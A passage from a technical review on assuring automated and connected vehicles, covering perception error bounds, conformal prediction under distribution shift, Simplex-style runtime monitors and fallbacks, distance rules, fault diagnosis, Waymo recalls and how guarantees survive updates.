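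The statement does not apply to a run chosen because it is foggy. It also does not mean that 95% of runs are 99% safe, or that this particular claim has a 95% chance of being true. For the same data, a higher c widens the intervals and usually lowers the p that the model checker can prove.

Peper and colleagues first tested the framework on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting two walls. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each, 115,200 in total. In the comparison with simulation, the model checker proved a success rate of at least 58.37%, while the agent succeeded in every run, so the bound was correct but more than 40 percentage points below the observed rate.

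Tile size can account for much of such a gap. In a separate test, the proven rate rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. A low bound may therefore be due more to a coarse model than to an unsafe system.

To validate the model in a new environment, Peper and colleagues record new estimates there and use them to update a prior belief about each tile's error rates. They then draw random sets of rates from the updated belief. The share of these sets that lie within the old intervals is the validation confidence, a Bayesian probability that depends on both the new data and the prior. It differs from c, which describes how often the method works over repeated studies.

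| Environment | Simulated success | Validation confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original data, four tests | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Target estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units, ten tests | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but these shifts were large enough to cut the success rate by about half or more. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model.

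The values of 0.65 to 0.78 are also medians over the tiles, so up to half the tiles had lower confidence. The theorem for new environments covers the most conservative version of the method, in which the model must be valid everywhere. If each of 576 tiles had an independent 70% chance of being valid, the chance of all being valid would be about 10⁻⁸⁹. The original guarantee may have a similar problem, because the published algorithm adjusts its confidence for the number of possible estimates within a tile but apparently not for the number of tiles.

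In the second test, a network used images to estimate the position of a small car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The data included 100 images for each of 1,008 tiles. The proven success rate was 99.91%, but this figure is for starting points where the car is already near the goal and moving at or close to its top speed. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation.

### Conformal prediction

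Conformal prediction puts an error margin on each estimate and does not require a model of the road. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses it for a car that follows another. The common split version works like this:

1. Train the network, then collect n new examples with known answers, the calibration set.
2. Calculate a score for each example, such as the error of the estimated gap in metres.
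3. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses.
4. Use this score as the margin around every new estimate.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 1.8 metres and the network estimates a gap of 40 metres, the output is 38.2 to 41.8 metres. The true gap lies within the margin with a probability of at least 95% even if the network is inaccurate, but an inaccurate network has a wide margin.

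If the new example is no different from the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent examples from the same source are exchangeable. Exchangeable examples all follow the same distribution but can depend on each other, like cards from a shuffled pack.

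The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and new examples, so it combines the two probabilities that "safe with probability p at confidence c" states separately. With 99 examples, about one calibration set in 20 produces a margin that covers less than 91% of new cases. The 95% is also an average over driving conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, a margin that covers 99% of cases by day and only 59% at night still reaches 95% overall.

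For a network that outputs classes, the method returns a set of possible classes instead of a margin. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds these sets into a Markov decision process. Each state of the process combines the system's true state with the set that perception outputs, so a model checker can analyse a controller that acts on the whole set.

### When conditions change

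*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. One is control-based shift, which occurs when a new controller takes the car into different situations, even if perception works as before in each of them. Suppose a margin fails to cover the true gap 2% of the time when the gap is below 40 metres and 14% of the time when it is above. If a quarter of the calibration data have gaps above 40 metres, the overall failure rate is 5%. A more cautious controller that keeps such gaps three quarters of the time raises the rate to 11%, although the network has not changed.

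Separate error rates for each state avoid this problem because they do not depend on how often the car visits a state. This also justifies using data recorded at 6 m/s for a braking test at 20 m/s, as long as the detection rate at a given distance does not depend on speed.

Deployment shift changes the true rates, for example when fog makes a pedestrian at 20 metres harder to recognise. Scarbro and Mangal guard against it by using intervals and blocking any action that is not safe enough for all rates within them. Their guarantee still requires the true rates to lie inside the intervals. An interval from a finite sample accounts only for chance in that sample, so it may not hold in weather that the sample lacks. More data narrow the interval and make it less tolerant of change. With 8,222 pedestrians, the interval in the example extends only about 1 percentage point either way, so fog that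 lowered the detection rate by 10 points would put the true rate far outside the interval.

Even in constant weather, a drive is a sequence of related situations, so its frames are not exchangeable. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (2024) identifies this as the obstacle to using conformal prediction on time series. One solution is to treat each manoeuvre as a single example and use its largest error as the score. But 3,000 frames may contain only 20 manoeuvres, in which case the 95% margin is the largest error in any of them.

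Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the margin during operation. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the share of misses approaches the target over time. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* notes that this guarantee is asymptotic and may not hold over a finite period. For example, the margin may shrink on an easy stretch of road just before the car enters fog, and several misses in a row could follow. The method also needs the true gap soon after each estimate, which requires a more accurate sensor or some other check.

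Weighted versions count calibration examples more heavily when they resemble the new conditions. If fog is ten times as common on a new route as in the calibration set, each foggy example counts ten times as much. An engineer has to know that ratio, and weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the calibration set.

### Shared data from other vehicles

*Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024) uses conformal methods with shared data to predict movements, and *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023) uses them to track objects. Exchangeability is harder to justify with shared data than for a single car, because the errors also depend on the other vehicles' sensors and on the radio.

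Suppose a network uses positions from a partner, and every message in the calibration set is 0.1 seconds old. The network learns to move a reported car travelling at 30 m/s forward by about 3 metres, and its 95% margin is 1 metre. On the road, the messages are 0.3 seconds old. If the network does not receive their age, it still moves the car by 3 metres, when 9 would be right. Its estimate is then off by 6 metres, so the margin covers almost no cases instead of 95%.

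An engineer can calibrate a separate margin for each range of message ages. Using the largest of these margins for every message gives at least 95% coverage whatever the mix of ages, as long as examples within each range remain exchangeable. If the engineer can prove that the message layer passes no message older than 0.3 seconds to the network, they need no data for older ones. When no usable message arrives, the car needs another margin, calibrated for its own sensors alone.

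Exchangeability within a range is still doubtful if the calibration data contain artificial delays. A real message may be late because a lorry blocks the line of sight, and the same lorry may hide part of the scene from the sensors. Late messages on the road would then come from harder scenes than recorded messages that an experimenter delayed at random.

Different sensors multiply the number of cases. With three ranges of message age, five types of sensor and one to four senders, there are 60 combinations if all senders share a sensor type and message age range. Bounding the error rate at 0.1% in each would take 180,000 error-free independent samples. For 95% confidence in all 60 bounds at once, it would take about 425,000. Mixed sensor types would add more combinations, and none of them would cover a sensor released later.

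Combining several vehicles' error rates requires a further assumption about how their errors are related. If two cars each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases, but the rate could be as high as 1% if they use the same detector and fail on the same people. *UNCAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the uncertainty of detected objects before fusing data from cooperating vehicles. Its stated coverage guarantee applies to one new observation, so the fused result needs either an argument about how the vehicles' errors depend on each other or its own calibration.

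No amount of calibration data protects against a dishonest sender. An attacker can choose false positions after learning how the receiver calculates its margin, so the past errors of honest senders do not bound the attacker's errors.

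## Checking at run time and handing over to a simpler controller

Test data cannot establish how a network behaves in conditions missing from the data, but software can check for signs of trouble while the vehicle drives. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, an unverified component drives as long as a runtime monitor confirms that the vehicle could still be brought to safety. Otherwise the monitor hands over to a fallback controller, which is simpler and easier to verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so the network can be any size.

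### When the fallback has to take over

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from that state, can avoid harm from then on. The monitor checks only at intervals, and the handover takes time. The monitor may therefore leave the learned component in charge only if the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state after one more checking period plus the switching delay, whatever the learned component does in between.

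If this condition holds at one check, then at the next check either it holds again or the monitor switches to the fallback in a state that the previous check found recoverable. By induction, a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state stays in one.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, switching takes another 0.1 seconds, and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 4 metres in those 0.2 seconds and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so the monitor has to switch unless the obstacle is at least 37.3 metres away. This assumes the car holds its speed until the brakes act. If the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, the required distance grows to 38.7 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the required distance is 70.7 metres even without that acceleration.

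For more complicated motion, the monitor can compute a reachable set while the vehicle is driving, within a fixed time limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a concrete basis for deciding whether to switch to the simpler controller.

The learned controller's freedom depends on how many states the engineer can prove recoverable. If the proof assumes 3 m/s² of braking everywhere, the monitor intervenes at 70.7 metres on a dry road where 37.3 would be enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that constructs the recoverable region for the current context and chooses among several fallback controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults in tests of path tracking for mobile robots.

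### Checking the order and age of messages

A message monitor has a simpler task than a model checker because it examines one actual run instead of all possible runs. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that intercepts messages between ROS nodes and passes them to a separate program, the oracle. The oracle checks them against a temporal-logic formula about the past, such as "every braking command refers to an obstacle report that arrived earlier". The monitor can then log a violation or withhold the offending message.

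ROS sends messages on named channels called topics. Messages normally arrive in order within a topic, but may not across topics. A braking command could reach the monitor before the obstacle report that caused it, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. The tool therefore keeps a buffer for each topic. It waits until every buffer contains a message, then releases the message with the earliest timestamp and repeats. Saadat and colleagues proved that the oracle receives all messages in the order of publication, provided that messages within each topic arrive in order.

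They tested the tool on a drone whose software reports the battery's charge, derives a status from it and sets warning lights. The monitor raised frequent false alarms in every run without reordering, but all its verdicts were correct with it.

Reordering adds delay, because one topic with infrequent messages holds up all the others. After the start, the drone's software did not request another change of lights until about the 60th charge report. At 25 reports a second, the earliest messages would have waited roughly 2.4 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 48 metres in that time, more than the 37.3 metres it needs to stop. Saadat and colleagues therefore recommend reordering for safety-critical systems in which time is not the main concern. They plan to add timeouts, but note that a timeout can break the order again if a message is late rather than lost.

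Buffering can also stop a system. If the monitor withholds message A until message B arrives, and a node sends B only after receiving A, the monitor and the node wait for each other forever. The team restructured the battery program to avoid this.

In a connected car, messages stop arriving on the topic that carries the leader's awareness messages when the leader leaves radio range, and a reordering monitor would then stop checking everything else. Message age therefore needs a separate check with its own clock, like the 300-millisecond limit in the timed automaton. In ROS 2, that check would need a separate proof that its timer runs on time. The published reordering feature also works only in ROS 1, but Autoware uses ROS 2.

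Similar checks work for the car's own sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends checking timestamps and frame sequences to catch software faults, which often produce missing, stale or empty frames. A camera that has slipped out of alignment still delivers fresh frames in the right order, so the monitor has to compare sensors with one another to detect this kind of calibration fault.

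### Comparing the car's perception with other observers

Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose a monitor for a car's perception. It merges the object lists that vehicles and roadside units broadcast with the positions that connected road users send, then compares the result with the car's own list. If the merged list contains a pedestrian the car missed, the fallback takes over. They outline a simulation to test the idea but report no detection rates.

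A disagreement between a car's own sensors and shared data is often not an error. In another highway simulation, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve*, found that even with perfect measurements, a car's own sensors located only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked the view. Adding shared data raised this to 98%. A monitor that raised an alarm for every vehicle missing from the car's own list would therefore raise false alarms for more than a quarter of nearby vehicles. To avoid this, the monitor first has to calculate which vehicles the car should be able to see.

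Measurement noise adds false alarms. With high noise, the shares fell to 50% and 75%, and wrongly matched reports created ghost vehicles. The monitor would flag each ghost as a vehicle that the car had missed.

The monitor should also compare the lists before fusion, because the combined picture can lack an object that the car had detected on its own. Guo and colleagues distinguish these cooperative perception errors from those in which the car had also missed the object.

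Where to run the monitor is an open question. A roadside computer is independent of the car's software, but the radio link adds delay, and every extra 0.1 seconds adds 2 metres to the 37.3. A monitor inside the car avoids the return trip to the roadside but needs enough computing power to process messages from many senders. Castelino and colleagues suggest ignoring sources above a certain delay, but acknowledge that this could exclude information relevant to safety.

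A disagreement also matters more in some places than in others. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) divides the surroundings into cells and assesses how reliable shared perception is in each one. A car could then ignore a disagreement about a distant car park but slow down for one about its own path. The cross-checks against false senders are still necessary, since a forged report of a pedestrian could otherwise trigger the fallback.

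### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check whether the network's input differs from the training data. A common method measures how far the features the network computes for an image are from those of training images, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar frames but also flags more ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of ordinary ones. At ten frames a second, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour. An engineer could require three flagged frames in a row before an alarm. If frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but the monitor would catch only 86% of unfamiliar scenes in their first three frames. The alarm would also come 0.2 seconds later, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. Real frames are correlated, so false alarms would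 fall by less.

Unfamiliarity is also only a proxy for error, since a network may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume and miss one in an ordinary coat. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) targets errors more directly by learning readable rules for when a perception component is untrustworthy. These rules also serve as a runtime monitor, but their classification accuracy is often below 100%. Such a monitor can make undetected failures rarer, but it cannot guarantee the timely alarm in every dangerous case that a sound handover requires.

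### Correcting single actions

A filter can change individual commands instead of handing over completely. It passes on the planner's command if that command is safe and otherwise substitutes the closest safe one.

The same car approaches the same obstacle with a filter that acts every 0.2 seconds and no further delay. The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. If the car is 37 metres away and holds its speed, it will be 33 metres away after 0.2 seconds, but it needs 33.3 metres to stop. The filter therefore brakes at about 0.5 m/s², just enough to keep the margin from becoming negative. The margin is then zero, so the filter has to brake at the full 6 m/s² in the next period.

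A control barrier function makes this smoother by limiting how fast the margin may shrink, for example to 10% per period. At 60 metres, the margin is 26.7 metres and may shrink by only 2.7 metres in the next period. Holding the speed would shrink it by 4 metres, so the filter already brakes at about 2 m/s². The ride is more comfortable, but the filter overrules the planner much earlier than safety requires.

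Jäger and colleagues object that filters must solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is driving and can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between commands. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters check only whether the next manoeuvre is safe, so a series of safe commands can still leave the vehicle unable to reach its destination. Its framework therefore also checks whether a high-level command leaves the remaining checkpoints reachable within the remaining budget.

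### Driving-distance rules

When other cars are moving, a filter or monitor needs a rule for the safe distance. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car resembles the gap formula from the beginning, but it allows for the follower accelerating at up to a during its reaction time ρ:

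d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2B).

Here v_L is the leader's speed, B is the hardest braking expected of the leader, and b is the braking the follower guarantees. If the gap falls below d, the follower must brake at b or harder within ρ seconds. With the earlier values and the same 2-metre margin, and with a = 2 m/s², the required gap at 30 m/s rises from 35.75 to 41.1 metres.

The proof is short, but the result depends heavily on the parameters. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower needs a gap of 52.3 metres. A radio message could supply the leader's actual braking capability, so the follower would not have to assume the worst case for every car.

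### When the monitor relies on the perception it checks

All these rules start from a measured distance. If the network misses an obstacle and outputs an empty object list, a monitor that uses the same list calculates that the car has unlimited room and leaves the network in control. As in the lane-change protocol, adding a perception contract's error limit to the required distance does not correct for a missed obstacle.

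*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) emphasises that a Simplex layout does not by itself make the monitor independent. The safety case must examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communication, timing and memory. It must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough.

**Geometric checks.** *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks a neural object detector with a lidar algorithm that involves no learning. A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. The line between neighbouring reflection points has a slope of 0 degrees on flat ground and 90 degrees on an upright obstacle. The algorithm reports an obstacle wherever this slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope changes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. At least one step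 must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle.

The algorithm does not need to classify the obstacle. In one of the four fatal crashes that Bansal and colleagues surveyed, the perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored them.

Taller obstacles can be detected from further away. Once regulations define the lowest obstacle that matters, the geometry gives a guaranteed detection range, which limits the speed. In the simulation, the limit was 17.7 m/s for an obstacle as tall as the rear of a saloon car, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The guaranteed range was therefore about 21 metres, although the lidar reaches 100 metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the same range would allow just under 15 m/s.

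They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. It detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces, so they counted no misses. The team made this judgement itself, and 16 scenes are few independent trials. In simulated drives below the speed limit, a car with a blinded neural detector did as well as one that braked from the start.

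The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also requires the lidar beams to return, which fog, dust and transparent surfaces can prevent. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth, so a 75-metre lidar would reach only 7.5 metres, limiting the car in the example to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). The car would also need a way to detect the haze. Bansal and colleagues further assume that all data inside the system arrive on time and without loss, which is the kind of property that proofs about the message layer can provide.

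**Using some learned outputs.** The lidar check brakes for harmless obstacles because it cannot determine which lane they are in. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore let the monitor use the lane boundaries that the neural network detects. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee as long as lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They also prove that the monitor must not use anything the obstacle detector itself depends on, because one fault could then disable both. This second theorem formalizes the objection about shared perception.

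They ran each system ten times in CARLA on each of two scenarios, with an obstacle that the neural detector had missed:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither monitored car completed the route with the obstacle in its lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test with another simulator, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planner so that it could plan a way around, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

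The independence condition only requires that lane and obstacle detection not use each other's output. Here both come from the same network and the same sensors, so glare could spoil both at once. The guarantee does not cover that case, and the risk is then higher than with the purely geometric monitor. If every fault had a 50% chance of affecting the next stage, the paper's formulas would give a failure probability of 75% for the network alone, 50% for Perception Simplex and 62.5% for Synergistic Simplex.

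**Fault diagnosis.** Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, present PerSyS, a monitor that tests whether the outputs of cameras, lidar, radar and fusion software agree with one another and with earlier outputs, without assuming that any particular module is trustworthy. They calculate how many faulty modules an engineer can identify from the pattern of passed and failed tests, using a theory developed in the 1960s to find broken processors in multiprocessor computers.

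With n modules, the number of identifiable faults is at most (n − 1)/2, and at least that many other modules must test each module. Four modules therefore allow one identifiable fault. If the camera disagrees with lidar and radar, and at most one of the three is faulty, the camera must be the faulty one. If lidar and radar instead fail in the same way, the test results are the same as for a faulty camera, so the method wrongly identifies the camera as faulty.

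Adding tests between successive outputs raised the limit for object detection from one fault to two. However, the theory then counts a module's failure in each run as a separate fault, so a camera that fails twice in a row already reaches the limit.

The team simulated an overturned lorry blocking the road. The open-source driving system Apollo failed to detect it in 14 of 20 runs and crashed each time. They did not let PerSyS stop the car but recorded when it would have done so:

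| Conditions | Correct critical alarms | False critical alarms | Average time from fault to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0% | 4.2 s |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.7 s |
| Rain | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.1 s |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the crashes. But the two percentages add up to 100 in every row, so they seem to measure how many alarms were justified, not how many crashes the monitor would have caught. The average warning of 3.7 seconds is ample, since a car travelling at 20 m/s would still be more than 70 metres from impact. A sound handover, though, requires every warning to be early enough, which an average cannot establish. The monitor needed little computing time, under 5 milliseconds for up to 25 modules.

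PerSyS was better at detecting faults than at locating them. When the team corrupted the satellite position for a fraction of a second, the monitor detected the problem every time but identified the right modules in only 46% of cases. The false position also corrupted the fused estimate, causing two faults when the system could identify only one. Detecting a fault is enough to trigger an emergency stop, but a fallback controller that has to steer needs reliable sensor data, so the faulty sensor must be identified. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what perception would output under each possible fault and uses the robot's control inputs to tell the faults apart. For example, a small change in speed could reveal that a distance reading has frozen.

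Diagnosis theory's guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of faults, so it does not solve the problem of common causes. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade the camera and the lidar together.

### When stopping is unsafe

The fallback in most of these designs brakes to a standstill. The calculation of 37.3 metres leaves out the car behind. If another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, it will hit the first car with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). This may still be the better outcome if the obstacle was real, but if the alarm was false, the monitor caused the crash.

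In a platoon travelling at 25 m/s with 15-metre gaps and equal brakes, each follower has to react within 0.6 seconds. A radio warning makes this easy, but if the monitor brakes because messages have stopped arriving, the warning to the cars behind may not arrive either. Gradually widening the gap is then safer than an emergency stop. Synergistic Simplex also has a milder response, releasing the accelerator for obstacles in neighbouring lanes.

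A stationary car is in danger in some places, such as on a level crossing, in the path of oncoming traffic during a turn, or halfway through a lane change. The soundness condition can cover these cases if the engineer does not count a standstill there as safe. A car approaching a level crossing at 20 m/s can stop short of the tracks only if the monitor intervenes at least 37.3 metres before them. If the monitor intervenes later and the car could stop on the tracks, the fallback must be able to drive across.

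Such a fallback needs information about where the road goes and whether the far side is clear. The simple lidar check detects obstacles but not lanes, so it cannot show where the road goes. The engineer would then have to either verify a fallback that relies on lane detection or equip the crossing with roadside sensors and a radio link, whose messages may fail to arrive.

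## Keeping a guarantee valid through updates, new roads and assessment

A correct proof about a model stays correct, but the car and its surroundings change after the engineers have finished. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the link between the two in one line:

(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G).

m is the model, x is the data from the design stage (such as training images), w is the real vehicle, and e is the conditions in which it drives. A tool proves the abstract guarantee Ĝ about m and x alone. The guarantee G on the road follows only if the assumption A holds for all four. After a change, an engineer therefore has to work out which of the four changed and which assumptions involve it.

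| Change | Proofs that stand | New test against the same bound | Proofs to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, same inputs and outputs | Message order; a controller proved safe for a given perception error; a fallback that doesn't use the network | Perception error; execution time | Any proof that used the old weights |
| Conditions outside the operational design domain | Properties of the software alone | Perception error; braking strength; radio delay | Proofs whose model lacks something on the new roads |
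| New message format or new senders | A controller proved safe for a given input error; signature protocols | Errors in received reports; accuracy of networks that use them | Decoding; queues and timing, if messages get longer or more frequent |

### Retraining a network

Suppose there is a proof that a car's brakes keep a safe distance as long as a network's estimate of the gap to the car ahead is accurate to within 1 metre. If the carmaker retrains the network, the proof still holds, because it assumes nothing else about the network. The engineer only has to test the new network against the same limit. The old network's results can't be used for this test, even if the two networks differ by a single training run.

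Frequent updates make such tests less reliable. A network with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 independent images. If 20 successive versions all have that error rate and each is tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require about 6,000 error-free images for each version. Reusing the old images is worse, because developers tend to keep the version that does best on them.

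The engineer has to redo any proof about the weights themselves, though not always from scratch. If the old proof left a margin, the engineer only has to show that the new output differs from the old one by no more than that margin. The small network in the verification example had the output y = h₁ + h₂, which never exceeds 2. If retraining changes this to 1.1h₁ + 1.1h₂, the output changes by at most 0.2, so the new network still meets the requirement y ≤ 2.5. It breaks the requirement y ≤ 2, which the old network met with no margin.

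Retraining can also invalidate proofs that do not refer to the network. A larger network takes longer to run, and in ROS 2 this delays everything on the same executor. In the earlier chain of three callbacks, 10 more milliseconds of execution time would raise the worst-case delay from 215 to 275 milliseconds. A monitor that uses the network's features to recognise unfamiliar images needs a new threshold, because retraining changes those features.

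### Leaving the operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that a vehicle's designers planned for. When a car drives from dry asphalt onto snow, the gap formula still holds because its proof covers every braking rate, so the engineer has to measure the two cars' new braking rates but doesn't need a new proof. If the follower can now brake at 3 m/s² and the leader, which has better tyres, at 4 m/s², the required gap at 30 m/s grows from 35.75 to 54.5 metres.

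A result computed for fixed numbers is harder to adapt. The cruise control proof covered a following vehicle that starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so a road with a different speed limit requires running the tool again, which takes only seconds. Perception has to pass new tests in new conditions, because a bound from one kind of weather may not hold in another.

On some roads the model itself is wrong. The lane-change protocol assumes that every car has a radio and follows the protocol. A single car without a radio in the target lane makes this assumption false, and no measurement can correct that. The engineer needs a different protocol with its own proof.

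**A recall over flooded roads.** Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, had to change its vehicles' domain in April 2026. An empty Waymo car had reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

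The filing describes no detection failure, so a tighter limit on perception errors would not have prevented this. The mistaken assumption was that the car could handle every condition in which it was approved to operate. The filing leaves the cause field blank and mentions no formal proof, so it does not show whether Waymo's engineers overlooked floods or misjudged how the car would respond to them.

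On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the approved scope with weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This interim remedy changes where and when the cars drive, but not how they respond to water. It also adds the assumption that weather data and maps can identify the roads at risk, which can fail if, for example, a burst water main floods a road on a dry day. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report.

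Restrictions did not solve the problem that led to another Waymo recall, of 3,871 vehicles. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may both apply: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo then changed the software, and by 29 June every car that could operate without a driver had the new version. An engineer who had proved something about how the old software recognised construction zones or prioritised hazards would have had to redo the proof in the same few weeks.

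### New message formats and senders

Suppose a revised format reports speed in steps of 0.01 m/s instead of 0.02. A receiver that still uses the old step reads a speed of 30 m/s as 60 m/s. The message is on time and correctly signed, and the decoded speed is within a range limit of 70 m/s, so the message passes every check. The proofs about order and delay remain valid, but the engineer has to redo the proof that the receiver decodes messages correctly. A version number in each message would let the receiver reject formats it does not know.

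A queue proof can stop holding when more cars send messages, even if the message format stays the same. If 12 cars each send ten messages a second and each message takes 5 milliseconds to process, the receiver needs 0.6 seconds of computing time every second. With 40 cars it needs 2 seconds, so a queue of any finite size eventually overflows. Longer signatures have a similar effect, because longer messages occupy the radio for longer. A Tamarin proof can still hold after the signature scheme changes, because it assumes only that nobody can forge a signature.

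An update to one manufacturer's cars can also break a guarantee in another's. In the earlier example, the gap error was at most 0.86 metres at a message age of 0.1 seconds. If the leader's new software reports positions half a metre less accurately, the limit rises to 1.36 metres and the 1-metre assumption in the following car's brake controller fails. When cars share features, the receiver's network may not be able to use the new data at all, because what the numbers mean depends on how the sender's network was trained. Senders could include the version of their perception software in their messages, so that receivers can ignore versions they have not tested.

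### How often researchers state their assumptions

An engineer needs a list of assumptions to decide what to recheck. To examine how published work describes assumptions, Li and colleagues selected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation. The team extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, including assumptions that a paper only implied.

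| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Simplifications, accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, limits of actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The shares are of 637 labels, because one assumption can have several. Sensing and perception therefore account for only about 54 labels in 104 papers. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%, yet perception assumptions were less prominent among safety guarantees than among feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating that assumption.

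Other explanations are possible. Some assumptions about sensors may have been counted under the broad label for simplifications, and researchers may have left others out because of page limits. The survey also excluded work on scheduling and security, which partly explains why only 2% of the guarantee labels concern timing and 1% security. The survey does not measure how many necessary assumptions the papers omitted, or how often anyone checked an assumption on a real system.

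The team recommends that researchers state limits on sensor noise, delay and missed detections, and show how relaxing these limits changes the guarantee. This would also help with updates. If a paper reports that a proof still holds with an error of 1.5 metres, an engineer whose new network has an error of 1.2 metres does not have to repeat the proof.

### Combining proofs, tests and road data

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The truck developer Aurora's broadest claim, in its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads".

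Suppose part of a safety case claims that a car does not hit the vehicle ahead. The argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The brakes keep a safe distance if the gap error is at most 1 metre | Proof |
| No message older than 0.1 seconds reaches the brake software | Proof, using measured execution times |
| The gap error exceeds 1 metre in at most 0.1% of cases | Test data |
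| The car can brake at 6 m/s² or more | Track tests |
| These conditions still hold in service | Road data |

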